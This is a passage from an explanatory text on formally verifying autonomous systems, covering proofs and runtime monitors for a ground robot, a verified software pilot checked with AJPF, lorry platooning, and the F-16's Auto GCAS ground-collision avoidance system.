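**The invariant holds at the start.** The robot begins at rest and clear of the obstacle. With v = 0, the invariant becomes d > 0, which is true.

**Each pass through the program preserves it.** This obligation has a case for each of the controller's options. If the robot stays stopped, nothing changes. If it brakes for a time t, its distance from the obstacle shrinks by vt − bt²/2. Its braking distance shrinks by the same amount, from v²/(2b) to (v − bt)²/(2b), so the spare room stays the same.

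If the robot accelerates for a time t, it travels vt + At²/2 and reaches a speed of v + At. The invariant survives if

d − (vt + At²/2) > (v + At)²/(2b)

which rearranges to

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt)

The right-hand side grows with t, and t is at most ε. Before accelerating, the controller checked the condition with t = ε, so the invariant holds throughout the period.

**The invariant implies the prohibition.** A braking distance is never negative, so d > v²/(2b) implies d > 0.

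An engineer can discover the condition for accelerating while attempting the proof. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes starting with a model in which the controller may accelerate at any time. The proof cannot succeed, and working out what is missing leads to the test that the controller needs. Attempted proofs can also expose faults in existing designs. Researchers using provers from this family found two flaws in the controller of a skull-base surgery robot and an unsafe braking parameter in a model of the European train-control system.

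### Curves and the prover

The full model has two dimensions and the robot can steer, so the exact formula for its position involves sines and cosines. A computer can't always decide arithmetic that includes them. Mitsch and colleagues avoided solving the equations by using differential invariants, which are facts about the motion that one can prove from rates of change alone. For example, they needed to show that the speed after t seconds equals the old speed plus the acceleration a times t. The two sides are equal at the start and both change at the rate a, so they stay equal.

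They proved in the same way that the robot stays inside a growing square around its old position. Whatever curve it follows, it never gets further away along either axis of the map than the distance it has driven, so the margin for a straight line is enough for every curve. The square simplifies the proof, but the robot may need about 1 m of clearance instead of 0.71 m if an obstacle lies at a diagonal to the map's axes.

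Mitsch and colleagues did the proofs in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for dL. KeYmaera breaks a claim about a program into claims about its parts until only arithmetic remains. It carried out 85% of the steps automatically, and the researchers supplied the invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic by hand.

According to Platzer, its successor, KeYmaera X, has under 2,000 lines of code in which an error could let a false proof through. It normally sends the final arithmetic to Mathematica or Z3, two much larger programs, so an error in either could also let a false proof through. Platzer notes that one can check some of their answers independently, but in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

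The models treat the robot and the obstacles as points. To account for a real robot's shape, engineers enlarge each obstacle by that shape and apply the same condition.

### Which collisions to forbid

No controller can guarantee that a moving obstacle will never touch the robot, because someone could drive a forklift into it while it is parked. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved four prohibitions. They took passive safety and passive friendly safety from earlier work by Maček and colleagues, and introduced passive orientation safety themselves.

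| Prohibition | What the robot must never do | Assumption about obstacles | What the robot remains free to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Touch an obstacle | They never move | Drive close to obstacles, if it can stop |
| Passive safety | Touch an obstacle while moving | They have a known top speed | Stop in the path of something that cannot avoid it |
| Passive friendly safety | Touch an obstacle while moving, or stop without leaving it room to brake | They also have a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time | Stand still while an inattentive driver hits it |
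| Passive orientation safety | While moving, touch an obstacle it could see, or leave the area it could see | They have a known top speed, and unseen ones keep out of its way | Ignore traffic behind it |

Passive safety needs a larger margin because the obstacle may approach while the robot is stopping. In the example, the robot may accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake for 1.1 s. An obstacle with a top speed V of 1 m/s can travel 1.2 m in that time, so the margin grows from 0.71 m to 1.91 m. In general, the added distance is Vv/b + (A/b + 1)εV.

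This makes the robot much slower indoors. With the 0.05 s control period, the speed limit in the corridor falls from 1.48 to 0.77 m/s, and in the doorway from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. For another robot in the comparison, which has a control period of 0.1 s and faces obstacles that can move at 2 m/s, the limit in the doorway is zero.

A robot can satisfy passive safety by stopping directly in front of a cyclist. Passive friendly safety rules this out by adding the obstacle's stopping distance, V²/(2b′) + τV, to the margin, where b′ is the obstacle's braking power and τ its reaction time. If the cyclist moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and takes half a second to react, the margin becomes 2.91 m. The proof has to show that the obstacle *can* stop in time, not that it will, so the claim is written in angle brackets.

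Passive orientation safety is for a robot that cannot see in every direction. Under passive safety, an obstacle close behind the robot would force it to stop, even if it could drive away. Passive orientation safety lets the robot drive away, but it must be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its curve, because an obstacle may be just outside that area. This suits roads with lanes, where drivers take responsibility for what is ahead of them. It is less suitable for an open hall, where two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow strip ahead can collide when their paths cross, even though both have followed the rule.

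### Errors in sensing and braking

The margins so far assume exact measurements and perfect brakes. Mitsch and colleagues also proved passive safety with bounded errors, where engineers know the largest possible error but not how likely each error is. In the running example, which starts from a margin of 1.91 m:

- If the robot's position could be wrong by 0.1 m, the margin grows by 0.1 m, to 2.01 m.
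- If the measured speed could be 0.1 m/s too low, the controller has to use 1.1 m/s in the formula, and the margin becomes 2.14 m.
- If the brakes might deliver only half their power while the motor still delivers all of its power, the margin becomes 3.62 m.

Weak brakes have the largest effect here because the robot travels farther before it stops and the obstacle has more time to approach. Each of these errors has its own model and proof, so a robot with all of them needs another proof for the combination. Mitsch and colleagues left errors in measuring the distance to obstacles for later work, although they expected these to be easier to handle than errors in the robot's position.

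Sometimes engineers have only a statistical bound, such as a speed that most pedestrians do not exceed. They can put that speed into the formula, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

### Whether the robot can still get anywhere

A condition that guarantees safety can also rule out safe manoeuvres. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot driving at 4 m/s around a circle 2 m in circumference. In a one-second control period it goes round twice and never gets more than about 0.64 m from where it began, but the square used in the proof allows for it being 4 m away. They therefore verified a version that measures the distance from the obstacle to the circle itself. This version is too strict for a slow robot on a large circle when an obstacle is beside a distant part of the route. The final controller accepts a manoeuvre if either test shows it to be safe.

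They also removed other sources of needless caution. One version lets the robot brake gently instead of choosing only between full acceleration and full braking. Another gives each obstacle its own top speed, so the robot doesn't have to allow for a wall moving towards it.

Proving that the robot will arrive takes further assumptions. For a straight lane without obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot can reach a goal region and will never overshoot it, provided the region is long enough for the robot to react and stop inside it. In their example, a robot approaching at 1 m/s needs a region longer than 0.6 m. This proof does not guarantee arrival, because a controller that is always free to brake may never set off. They therefore wrote another controller that cannot stop without a reason, and proved that it always meets a sufficiently generous deadline. Starting from rest 10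 m from the region, the example robot needs a deadline of more than 12.1 s.

Crossing an intersection is harder because another vehicle could park in the middle of it. The proof rules this out by assuming that the other vehicle never falls below some minimum speed.

### ModelPlex: a monitor from the proof

All of these results concern a model, and Mitsch and colleagues report no trial with a physical robot. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives a runtime monitor from the verified model. The monitor checks whether a real robot's behavior still fits the model.

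The monitor compares readings from before and after a step, checking whether any run of the model leads from the earlier values to the later ones. In dL this is the formula `⟨model⟩(x = x⁺)`, where x⁺ stands for the later values. The formula contains differential equations and open choices, so a robot could not evaluate it quickly while driving. ModelPlex therefore uses a proof to reduce it to ordinary inequalities beforehand. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains ModelPlex's central theorem, that a system that satisfies these inequalities keeps the safety property proved for the model.

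For the passive safety controller, the resulting monitor accepts three kinds of decision:

- The controller brakes fully and changes nothing else.
- The robot is already stopped, and the controller orders no acceleration and no turning.
- The controller orders an acceleration within the robot's limits and a curve that fits its speed, and the margin to the obstacle is large enough.

The monitor also checks that the obstacle's measured speed does not exceed V. Any route planner can propose the decisions. Engineers use the monitor much as they use Simplex, a switching arrangement illustrated later by the fighter aircraft, but ModelPlex derives its monitor from the model, with a proof, and can check the surroundings as well as the controller. Researchers have since used the same logic in work on robots that learn and on collision advice for aircraft.

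Platzer uses a bouncing ball to show how a monitor can expose an inaccurate model. He proves that a ball dropped from a given height never rises above that height, in a model where the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first bounce. The ball still does not rise above its starting height, so the alarm indicates an unrealistic assumption rather than a danger. A model that allows for some loss of speed would avoid the alarm. Models of robots need similar tolerance, since real sensor readings never match a differential equation exactly.

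### VeriPhy: from the monitor to machine code

A correct formula can still give the wrong result when a computer evaluates it. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but a processor rounds them. If the true distance is just below the margin and the computer rounds it up, the robot will accelerate when it should brake.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that turns a model proved in KeYmaera X into machine code without losing the guarantee. The code stores each quantity as lower and upper bounds on its true value, so rounding cannot make an unsafe action appear safe. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then produces the program that runs on the robot.

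Their example is a robot in a corridor. It drives slowly for the strength of its brakes, so they model it as able to stop at once. It may therefore drive whenever the distance ahead is at least εV, where V is now the robot's own top speed. The generated program, called a sandbox, surrounds an unverified controller and repeats these steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes a speed.
2. The controller monitor checks the proposal. If it fails, the fallback controller stops the robot.
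3. The robot carries out the approved action.
4. The sandbox reads the sensors again, and a plant monitor checks whether the robot and its surroundings have behaved as the model allows.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on commodity robot hardware. This shows that the chain works outside a theorem prover, but not how often such a robot would meet conditions outside its model. Platzer describes demonstrations of these methods up to 2019 as small in scale. The researchers later rebuilt the method on a logic of games to make it more robust and to support more kinds of model, according to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*.

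The guarantee also relies on parts that VeriPhy does not verify. Bohrer and colleagues list the cores of two more theorem provers, about 12,000 lines of code, along with a handwritten parser and the arithmetic solvers. They also assume the unverified controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory. On the unmanned aircraft, seL4 provided that kind of isolation.

### When the monitor is too late

The sandbox catches a bad decision before the robot acts on it, so the fallback controller can replace it. But the sandbox can detect that the surroundings no longer match the model only after the mismatch has occurred. In VeriPhy, the plant monitor then signals an error. Mitsch and colleagues suggest a fail-safe action such as stopping, but the proof doesn't cover what happens next because it depends on a model that no longer fits.

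Suppose the robot from the first example drives onto a wet floor where its brakes have half the assumed power. A stationary obstacle is 0.72 m away, just over the 0.71 m margin, so the monitor correctly lets the robot accelerate. After 0.1 s, the robot is moving at 1.1 m/s with about 0.62 m left, and it begins to brake. At the next reading, its speed is 1.05 m/s instead of the predicted 1.0 m/s, so the monitor reports a mismatch. The robot now has 0.51 m left but needs 1.10 m to stop. Its only fallback is to brake, which it is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.77 m/s.

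The monitor worked correctly, and a faster one would not have helped, because no monitor can detect weak brakes until the robot uses them. If the engineers had made the model more cautious by assuming the weaker brakes from the start, the margin would have been 1.32 m, and the robot would not have accelerated.

Some departures from the model leave the robot more time to react. Suppose the model assumes that people move at no more than 1 m/s, and someone runs towards the robot at 3 m/s. The monitor can detect this as soon as the sensors measure the runner's speed. A robot moving at 1 m/s takes one second to stop, so it will be stationary before they meet if the runner is more than 3.5 m away when it starts braking. If the runner comes round a corner 2 m away, they collide after about half a second, with the robot still moving at nearly 0.5 m/s. The monitor therefore helps only if the sensors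 can detect people far enough away, which depends on the building as well as the robot.

The sensors are harder to check, because the monitor has no other source of information about the world. If a laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door, its readings may be consistent with an empty corridor, and every inequality the monitor checks will hold until the robot hits the door. Platzer argues that proofs and monitors can eliminate the controller's safety-relevant errors, provided that the sensors' errors stay within known bounds. He thinks the real challenge that remains is to establish those bounds with as little doubt as possible.

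## A software pilot that must not choose to break the rules of the air

The ground robot's proofs concern where the robot goes, so they depend on its brakes, its sensors and the speed of everything around it. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster (2013) propose proving only that the machine never chooses an option that it believes will lead to something bad. They argue that nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to, but engineers can check how the software decides. Other methods, such as control theory and flight tests, have to deal with what happens after the software chooses.

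### A small agent above the autopilot

Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide an autonomous aircraft into three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, which engineers test in the real world. The middle layer is conventional control software, such as an autopilot, which engineers analyse mathematically and test in simulation. The top layer is a program they call a rational agent, which makes the decisions a pilot would make, such as where to fly and how to respond to a fault. They use formal verification only for the agent.

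A rational agent is a program that stores its reasons for acting as beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a statement in the program's memory, such as `altitude(1000)`, and it may be false. A goal is something the program is trying to bring about, and it becomes an intention when the program selects a plan for it. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) points out that these words are metaphors and that the program does not have beliefs in the full human sense.

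Properties of such an agent need a few symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| B p | The agent believes p |
| I p | The agent intends p |

An ordinary safety property has the form □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) replace it with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The corresponding rule for choices is B(p ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I p. If the agent believes that achieving p will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend p.

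The checker explores every situation the agent could face, so the agent has to be small. A sensor might report an aircraft 541.2 feet away, flying at 161.3 knots on a heading of 220.8 degrees, and there are far too many such readings to check. The agent's decisions usually depend only on whether the separation is safe, which gives the checker two cases. Other software therefore converts the measurements into simple statements before they reach the agent.

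The researchers therefore examine the choice in detail and leave out most of the motion. Mitsch and colleagues did the reverse for the ground robot.

### Writing the pilot in Gwendolen

Webster and colleagues built an agent called the Executive to fly a simulated unmanned aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. They wrote it in Gwendolen, a programming language designed for agents that people intend to verify. A Gwendolen program is mostly a list of plans, each with the form

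`event : guard <- deeds`

When the event occurs and the guard is true, the agent carries out the deeds. In one simple plan, the event is a new goal to get taxi clearance, the guard is that the agent has not asked yet, and the deed is to send a request to air traffic control.

The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems, which cover air traffic control, nearby aircraft, the weather and airspace, fuel, position, route planning and the condition of the aircraft. It polls each in turn instead of letting them send messages at any time. This prevents messages from overwhelming the Executive and reduces the number of orders in which they can arrive, so the checker has fewer cases to explore.

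### From the rules of the air to logic

The rules of the air tell pilots how to behave around other aircraft and at airports. The British version has about 15,000 words, and according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), formalising all of it would be impractical. Some passages have more than one reasonable interpretation, and others depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intentions.

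Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) started with three rules in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They deliberately included two that could conflict when an aircraft near an airport needs to turn left for navigation just as another approaches head-on.

| Rule, in short | Property of the agent |
|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on and there is danger of collision | □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)) |
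| Near an airport, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |

The last property is that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance.

The 2014 study extended the list to 23 requirements. Fifteen came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of pilots but not covered by the written rules. Several of these require the Executive to keep requesting updates from a subsystem. Without them, the other properties would mean little. An agent that never checked for other aircraft would never believe that one was approaching, so it could satisfy the collision rule by flying straight on.

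Turning a rule into logic can also weaken it. In the 2014 version, the collision property became

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

When the Executive enters its "emergency avoid" phase, the route planner calculates a turn to the right, so the proof about the agent no longer covers the direction of the turn. The property is also a liveness property, because ◇ means "eventually", and an agent that waited a minute before reacting would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues suggest that checkers that can handle time limits could help with rules that require prompt action.

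A pilot should sometimes break the written rule. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn to its left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. The 2011 report describes a second version of the agent that turns left in this case. This version violates the original property, so the researchers replaced that property with separate ones for when the other aircraft is turning left, turning right or giving no sign. The new agent satisfied all of them. The checker could not determine which version of the rule was right, so the researchers had to decide that as a question of validation.

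### Trying every combination of perceptions

The checker, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs developed at NASA. AJPF runs the agent's own code on a modified Java virtual machine. Most model checkers instead examine a separate description of a program, so someone must also show that the description matches the code.

To check the property, the researchers replace the outside world with a simple program that supplies perceptions at random. If the Executive has asked for taxi clearance, for example, permission may or may not have arrived the next time it looks. AJPF saves the program's state at this point, follows the run in which permission arrived, then goes back and follows the run in which it did not. It does the same at every later choice and tests the property at each step.

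The result doesn't depend on how likely the perceptions are, or even on whether they make physical sense. If the agent obeys the taxi rule under every combination of perceptions, it obeys it under the combinations that occur in practice.

Checking is slow when it runs the real code. Checking a rule on the Gwendolen agent took minutes or hours, while SPIN, a conventional model checker, took milliseconds on a basic version of the aircraft that Webster and colleagues had also written.

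To test whether the method would catch a typical programming mistake, the researchers changed the agent so that it no longer prioritized avoiding a collision over navigating. The faulty agent began to turn right to avoid the other aircraft, then turned left to follow its route. AJPF reported the violation.

### An error that the flight simulator missed

AJPF also found a mistake that nobody had planted. The Executive must eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. Otherwise it could keep an old reading alongside a new one, use the old one and approve a route that needs more fuel than the aircraft has.

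AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in the mission but didn't delete the first, which it received when the agent was planning how to taxi to the runway. The researchers added one instruction and ran the check again. This time AJPF had to explore everything instead of stopping at the first violation, and confirmed the property after 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds and 365 states.

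The team had already flown the agent in a detailed flight simulator without noticing the error. The aircraft always carried enough fuel in those flights, so choosing the wrong reading would have made no difference. This is good evidence that the method finds errors that ordinary simulation can miss, although it comes from a single error in a research prototype.

### Rules that mention distance

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vehicle, vessel or structure. Checking an agent that knows only "safe" and "unsafe" cannot show that the aircraft keeps this distance, so Webster and colleagues gave the checker a simple model of two aircraft flying towards each other. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the aircraft in the model kept the required distance every time.

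They then compared the model with the flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. With a realistic rate of turn, the model's distance fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator's. The error did not matter for a 500-foot rule, but the aircraft would have met a 900-foot rule in the model and broken it in the simulator.

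The more realistic model also covers fewer situations. It contains one intruder, approaching head-on at a constant altitude, whereas the random perceptions in the earlier checks stood for any traffic. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail, because a detailed model may never produce some of the situations that the agent must handle.

### Joining a convoy of lorries

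On a motorway, a correct decision can still come too late. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) studies convoys in which a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically, about five metres apart. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader's software agent for permission. The agent tells the vehicle that will be behind the new one to drop back, waits until the gap is about 17 metres, and then agrees. The joining driver changes lane by hand, and the automatic speed and steering controls then take over.

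One prohibition is that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. AJPF could check this for one vehicle's agent, but it could not handle the whole convoy and had no way to deal with time. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the work:

- They used AJPF to check the agent's code while a simple program supplied every combination of messages and perceptions, with no limits on timing.
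- They replaced each agent with a small diagram of its inputs and outputs, and checked a leader and three followers with Uppaal, a model checker that handles clocks.

The AJPF checks took about 12 hours for some properties, while Uppaal took less than three seconds. Kamali and colleagues proved that both sets of results hold for the complete system. The surroundings modelled in the AJPF check allow everything that the real surroundings allow and more, so a property that holds in the check also holds in the convoy. The timing results carry over because the agent's calculation time is short enough to ignore. The proof does not cover properties that mix beliefs with deadlines, such as "within five seconds, the vehicle believes that the leader has agreed".

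A Uppaal proof shows that when a vehicle has the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the chosen place has already made room. The AJPF result shows that the vehicle changes lane only if it believes it has that agreement. Together, they mean that in the model the vehicle changes lane only when there is a gap. A forged message would break this guarantee, since the vehicle could then believe in an agreement that the leader never gave.

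Kamali and colleagues built the timing diagrams by hand and checked that the agent's code behaves as the diagrams describe, but they wanted a tool to generate the diagrams automatically. A more serious gap is that the verified agent has no procedure for delayed messages. A real convoy would have to keep its vehicles safe during a short delay and break up after a long one. When the researchers added these procedures, the agent became too large for AJPF to verify any property. The proof therefore leaves out some of the situations in which a convoy is most likely to be in danger.

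*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) extended the earlier work with a model of space in which each vehicle reserves the stretch of road it needs to operate safely.

### A correct choice can still cause harm

Suppose an unmanned aircraft taxis across a runway without permission and another aircraft hits it. The proof rules out one cause of this accident, that the agent taxied with no clearance in its memory. But the accident could still happen if the radio software misread a refusal as permission. The agent would then believe it had clearance and be right to taxi given that belief, so the proof would still hold.

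Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this. They separate whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs from how accurate those beliefs are, and their method addresses only the choices. They consider the distinction important in itself, because people may judge a robot that knowingly causes danger more harshly than one that does so by accident.

They justify such a limited guarantee mainly by comparing the software with a human pilot. An aircraft manufacturer does not have to certify the pilot. Regulators assume that a qualified crew will try to keep the aircraft safe, and a safety analysis rarely goes beyond that assumption. With no pilot on board, the manufacturer has to show that the software's decisions are acceptable. The evidence about a small agent is stronger in one respect, because AJPF can examine every choice the agent might make, which no authority can do for a human pilot.

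The comparison works only for decision-making, and a pilot also has to see well and control the aircraft to get a licence. A human pilot can notice that an instrument reading makes no sense, whereas the agent can reason only with the statements its designers gave it. If none of those statements describes a parachutist, the agent could fly into one without knowing it.

The guarantee can also help investigators after an accident. Dennis and colleagues note that operators may have to report accidents and near misses, and that an agent can explain its choices by its beliefs and goals. If the verified code was running, investigators can rule out a deliberate breach of the verified rules and look at the sensors, the control software or the rules themselves. That doesn't settle who was at fault, because the agent may have made the best choice it could with a bad sensor that somebody had fitted.

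However, most harm may come from false beliefs, and a proof about choices would then prevent few accidents. When the Little Bird lost control in Boeing's simulator, for example, its software had chosen the right settings for a helicopter on the ground, but the helicopter was in the air. In their 2011 report, Webster and colleagues gave a model of their aircraft a sensor that misses 5% of the aircraft approaching head-on, and the model then obeyed the rule about turning right on only 87% of its possible paths. The drop is larger than 5%, probably because a path can include several encounters and one miss is enough to break the rule. The model is too simple for these figures to predict how a real aircraft would perform. But certification can require that a single failure cause a catastrophe no more than once in a billion flying hours, and a proof about the agent's choices does not make a sensor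 that reliable.

The proof is more useful as part of a larger argument. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a robot searching rubble for survivors. They proved that it leaves an area only if it believes it has found someone or that the area is empty. If engineers can separately show that its sensors detect people reliably, it follows that the robot leaves only if it has found someone or the area really is empty. The proof about the agent then works like one of the contracts in the unmanned aircraft's architecture, with accurate sensors as its assumption.

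In operation, the verified program makes the decisions itself, and no separate monitor enforces the prohibition on the Executive. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot can take over at any time, and they tested the program only in simulation. Before a regulator could accept the results, AJPF would have to pass the assessment that aviation authorities require for verification tools. Costello and Xu later wrote in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* that there was still no clear path to certifying an autonomous aircraft to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

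## A fighter aircraft that must not fly into the ground

Webster and colleagues could check their software pilot because it was a small program. A human pilot may faint in a hard turn or lose track of the ground while aiming at a target, and controllers produced by machine learning are usually too complicated to check in this way. In both cases, engineers can leave the pilot unverified and add a separate component that takes over when a crash is imminent.

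The US Air Force has fitted such a component to many of its F-16 fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system.

### A complex controller and a simple one

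Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but may not change, add or delete any. A checker then reads through the result once. If the items are out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, whether a program or a person does the fast sorting.

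It is often impossible to tell whether a controller's command is correct. Sha instead checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command, and allows the command if it could. His example is the Boeing 777. Its main flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary controller can handle.

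Engineers still have to verify that the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switch, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults they have allowed for. On the unmanned aircraft, seL4 guaranteed the first of these.

Aerospace engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. The ground robot's sandbox worked similarly, with a monitor derived from a proof.

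### The recoverable set

The switch has to act while the fallback can still succeed. No controller can save an aircraft that is 10 m above the ground and diving at 100 m/s. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback, if it took over immediately, would never break the prohibition. This set depends on both the aircraft and the fallback, since a stronger pull-up can rescue the aircraft from a lower height.

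The main controller hands over to the fallback if it could take the system outside the recoverable set before the next check. The proof uses the invariant that the system is always in the recoverable set, so the system must start there. If the main controller stays in charge, the next state is also recoverable, because otherwise the check would have triggered a handover. If the fallback takes over, the system stays in the set by definition. The argument holds for any main controller, including an unconscious pilot.

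Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s and its fallback can accelerate it upwards at 40 m/s². Stopping the descent takes 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 m, so at this speed the aircraft is recoverable above 125 m. The switch checks every 0.1 s, and in that time the pilot could steepen the dive by up to 10 m/s². In the worst case:

- The aircraft falls 10.05 m before the next check.
- It is then descending at 101 m/s.
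- The fallback needs another 127.51 m to stop the descent.

The switch must therefore hand over unless the aircraft is above 137.56 m. This is the ground robot's stopping calculation applied to height.

If the aircraft is at 138 m, the pilot keeps control. In the worst case, the fallback takes over at the next check and the aircraft clears the ground by 44 cm. That satisfies the proof, but a real system needs a buffer.

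It also has to account for the aircraft's orientation, along with its height and speed. An upside-down aircraft has to roll upright before it can pull up. If the roll takes two seconds and the aircraft keeps descending at 100 m/s, it loses another 200 m, which raises the boundary of the recoverable set from 125 m to 325 m.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to find the boundary. Engineers can calculate the whole set before the flight, but this quickly becomes impractical for a complicated aircraft. Or the aircraft's computer can simulate the fallback from the current state during the flight and check whether it succeeds. This is easier because the computer follows only one path at a time, but predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. The computer also checks only a finite number of points along the path,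 which does not strictly prove that the aircraft stays clear between them.

### How Auto GCAS recovers an F-16

Auto GCAS simulates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a terrain profile from a digital elevation map, with buffers added. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes control. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system uses no machine learning.

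Hobbs and colleagues explain why the F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers can verify it in advance, it takes little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training. A manoeuvre calculated for each situation might sometimes recover the aircraft from a lower height, but it would be harder to verify and pilots might not understand what the aircraft was doing.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

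### The rule against needless intervention

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It makes sense to put preventing collisions last because pilots can turn the system off, and in a study during its development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so.

To find out when a recovery counts as needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it would still work. In the example above, the aircraft falls 150 m in that time, so the recovery should begin between 275 m and 125 m. The allowances for errors in the map, the navigation and the strength of the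 pull-up must all fit within those 150 m.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with a lift, where a false alarm only keeps the doors from closing and somebody takes the stairs. Lift designers can therefore accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on a passenger.

Further exceptions follow from the first two requirements. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the oncoming air, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system therefore enforces the rule "never fly into the ground" only when it is on and working, none of these exceptions applies, and the pilot does not override it.

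Researchers are still trying to reduce needless interventions. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue that earlier work paid too little attention to the problem and propose a controller that adapts to the main flight parameters.

### What was proved and what was tested

The proof about the recoverable set assumes that the model's predictions are exact. For the real F-16, the published evidence is largely from flight tests. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. Pilots reproduced typical F-16 accidents to see whether the system would prevent them, and flew close to the desert floor to see whether it would intervene needlessly.

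The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. AFRL now credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither organisation dates its figure.

This is strong evidence that the system works, especially in cases like the unconscious student's, where a crash was otherwise very likely. It does not show how often the system fails. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, but a dozen rescues are too few to confirm such a precise figure. Engineers kept finding problems after the system entered service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the squadron that had tested it was still testing fixes in 2016.

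### Switching too late

A switch can follow its rule exactly and still act too late if the model is wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the fallback takes over at 128 m with the aircraft descending at 101 m/s, but the pull-up delivers 30 m/s² instead of the modeled 40. The aircraft hits the ground at about 50 m/s. As with the ground robot's brakes on a wet floor, the monitor cannot detect the weak pull-up until the recovery has begun.

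If the engineers had assumed 30 m/s² from the start, the switch would have acted at about 180 m. That is still within the 1.5-second limit but uses more than a third of the 150 m available for all errors.

False information can be worse than a weak pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation system that causes Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software checks are meant to catch such failures and block the automatic recovery, but this leaves the pilot unprotected.

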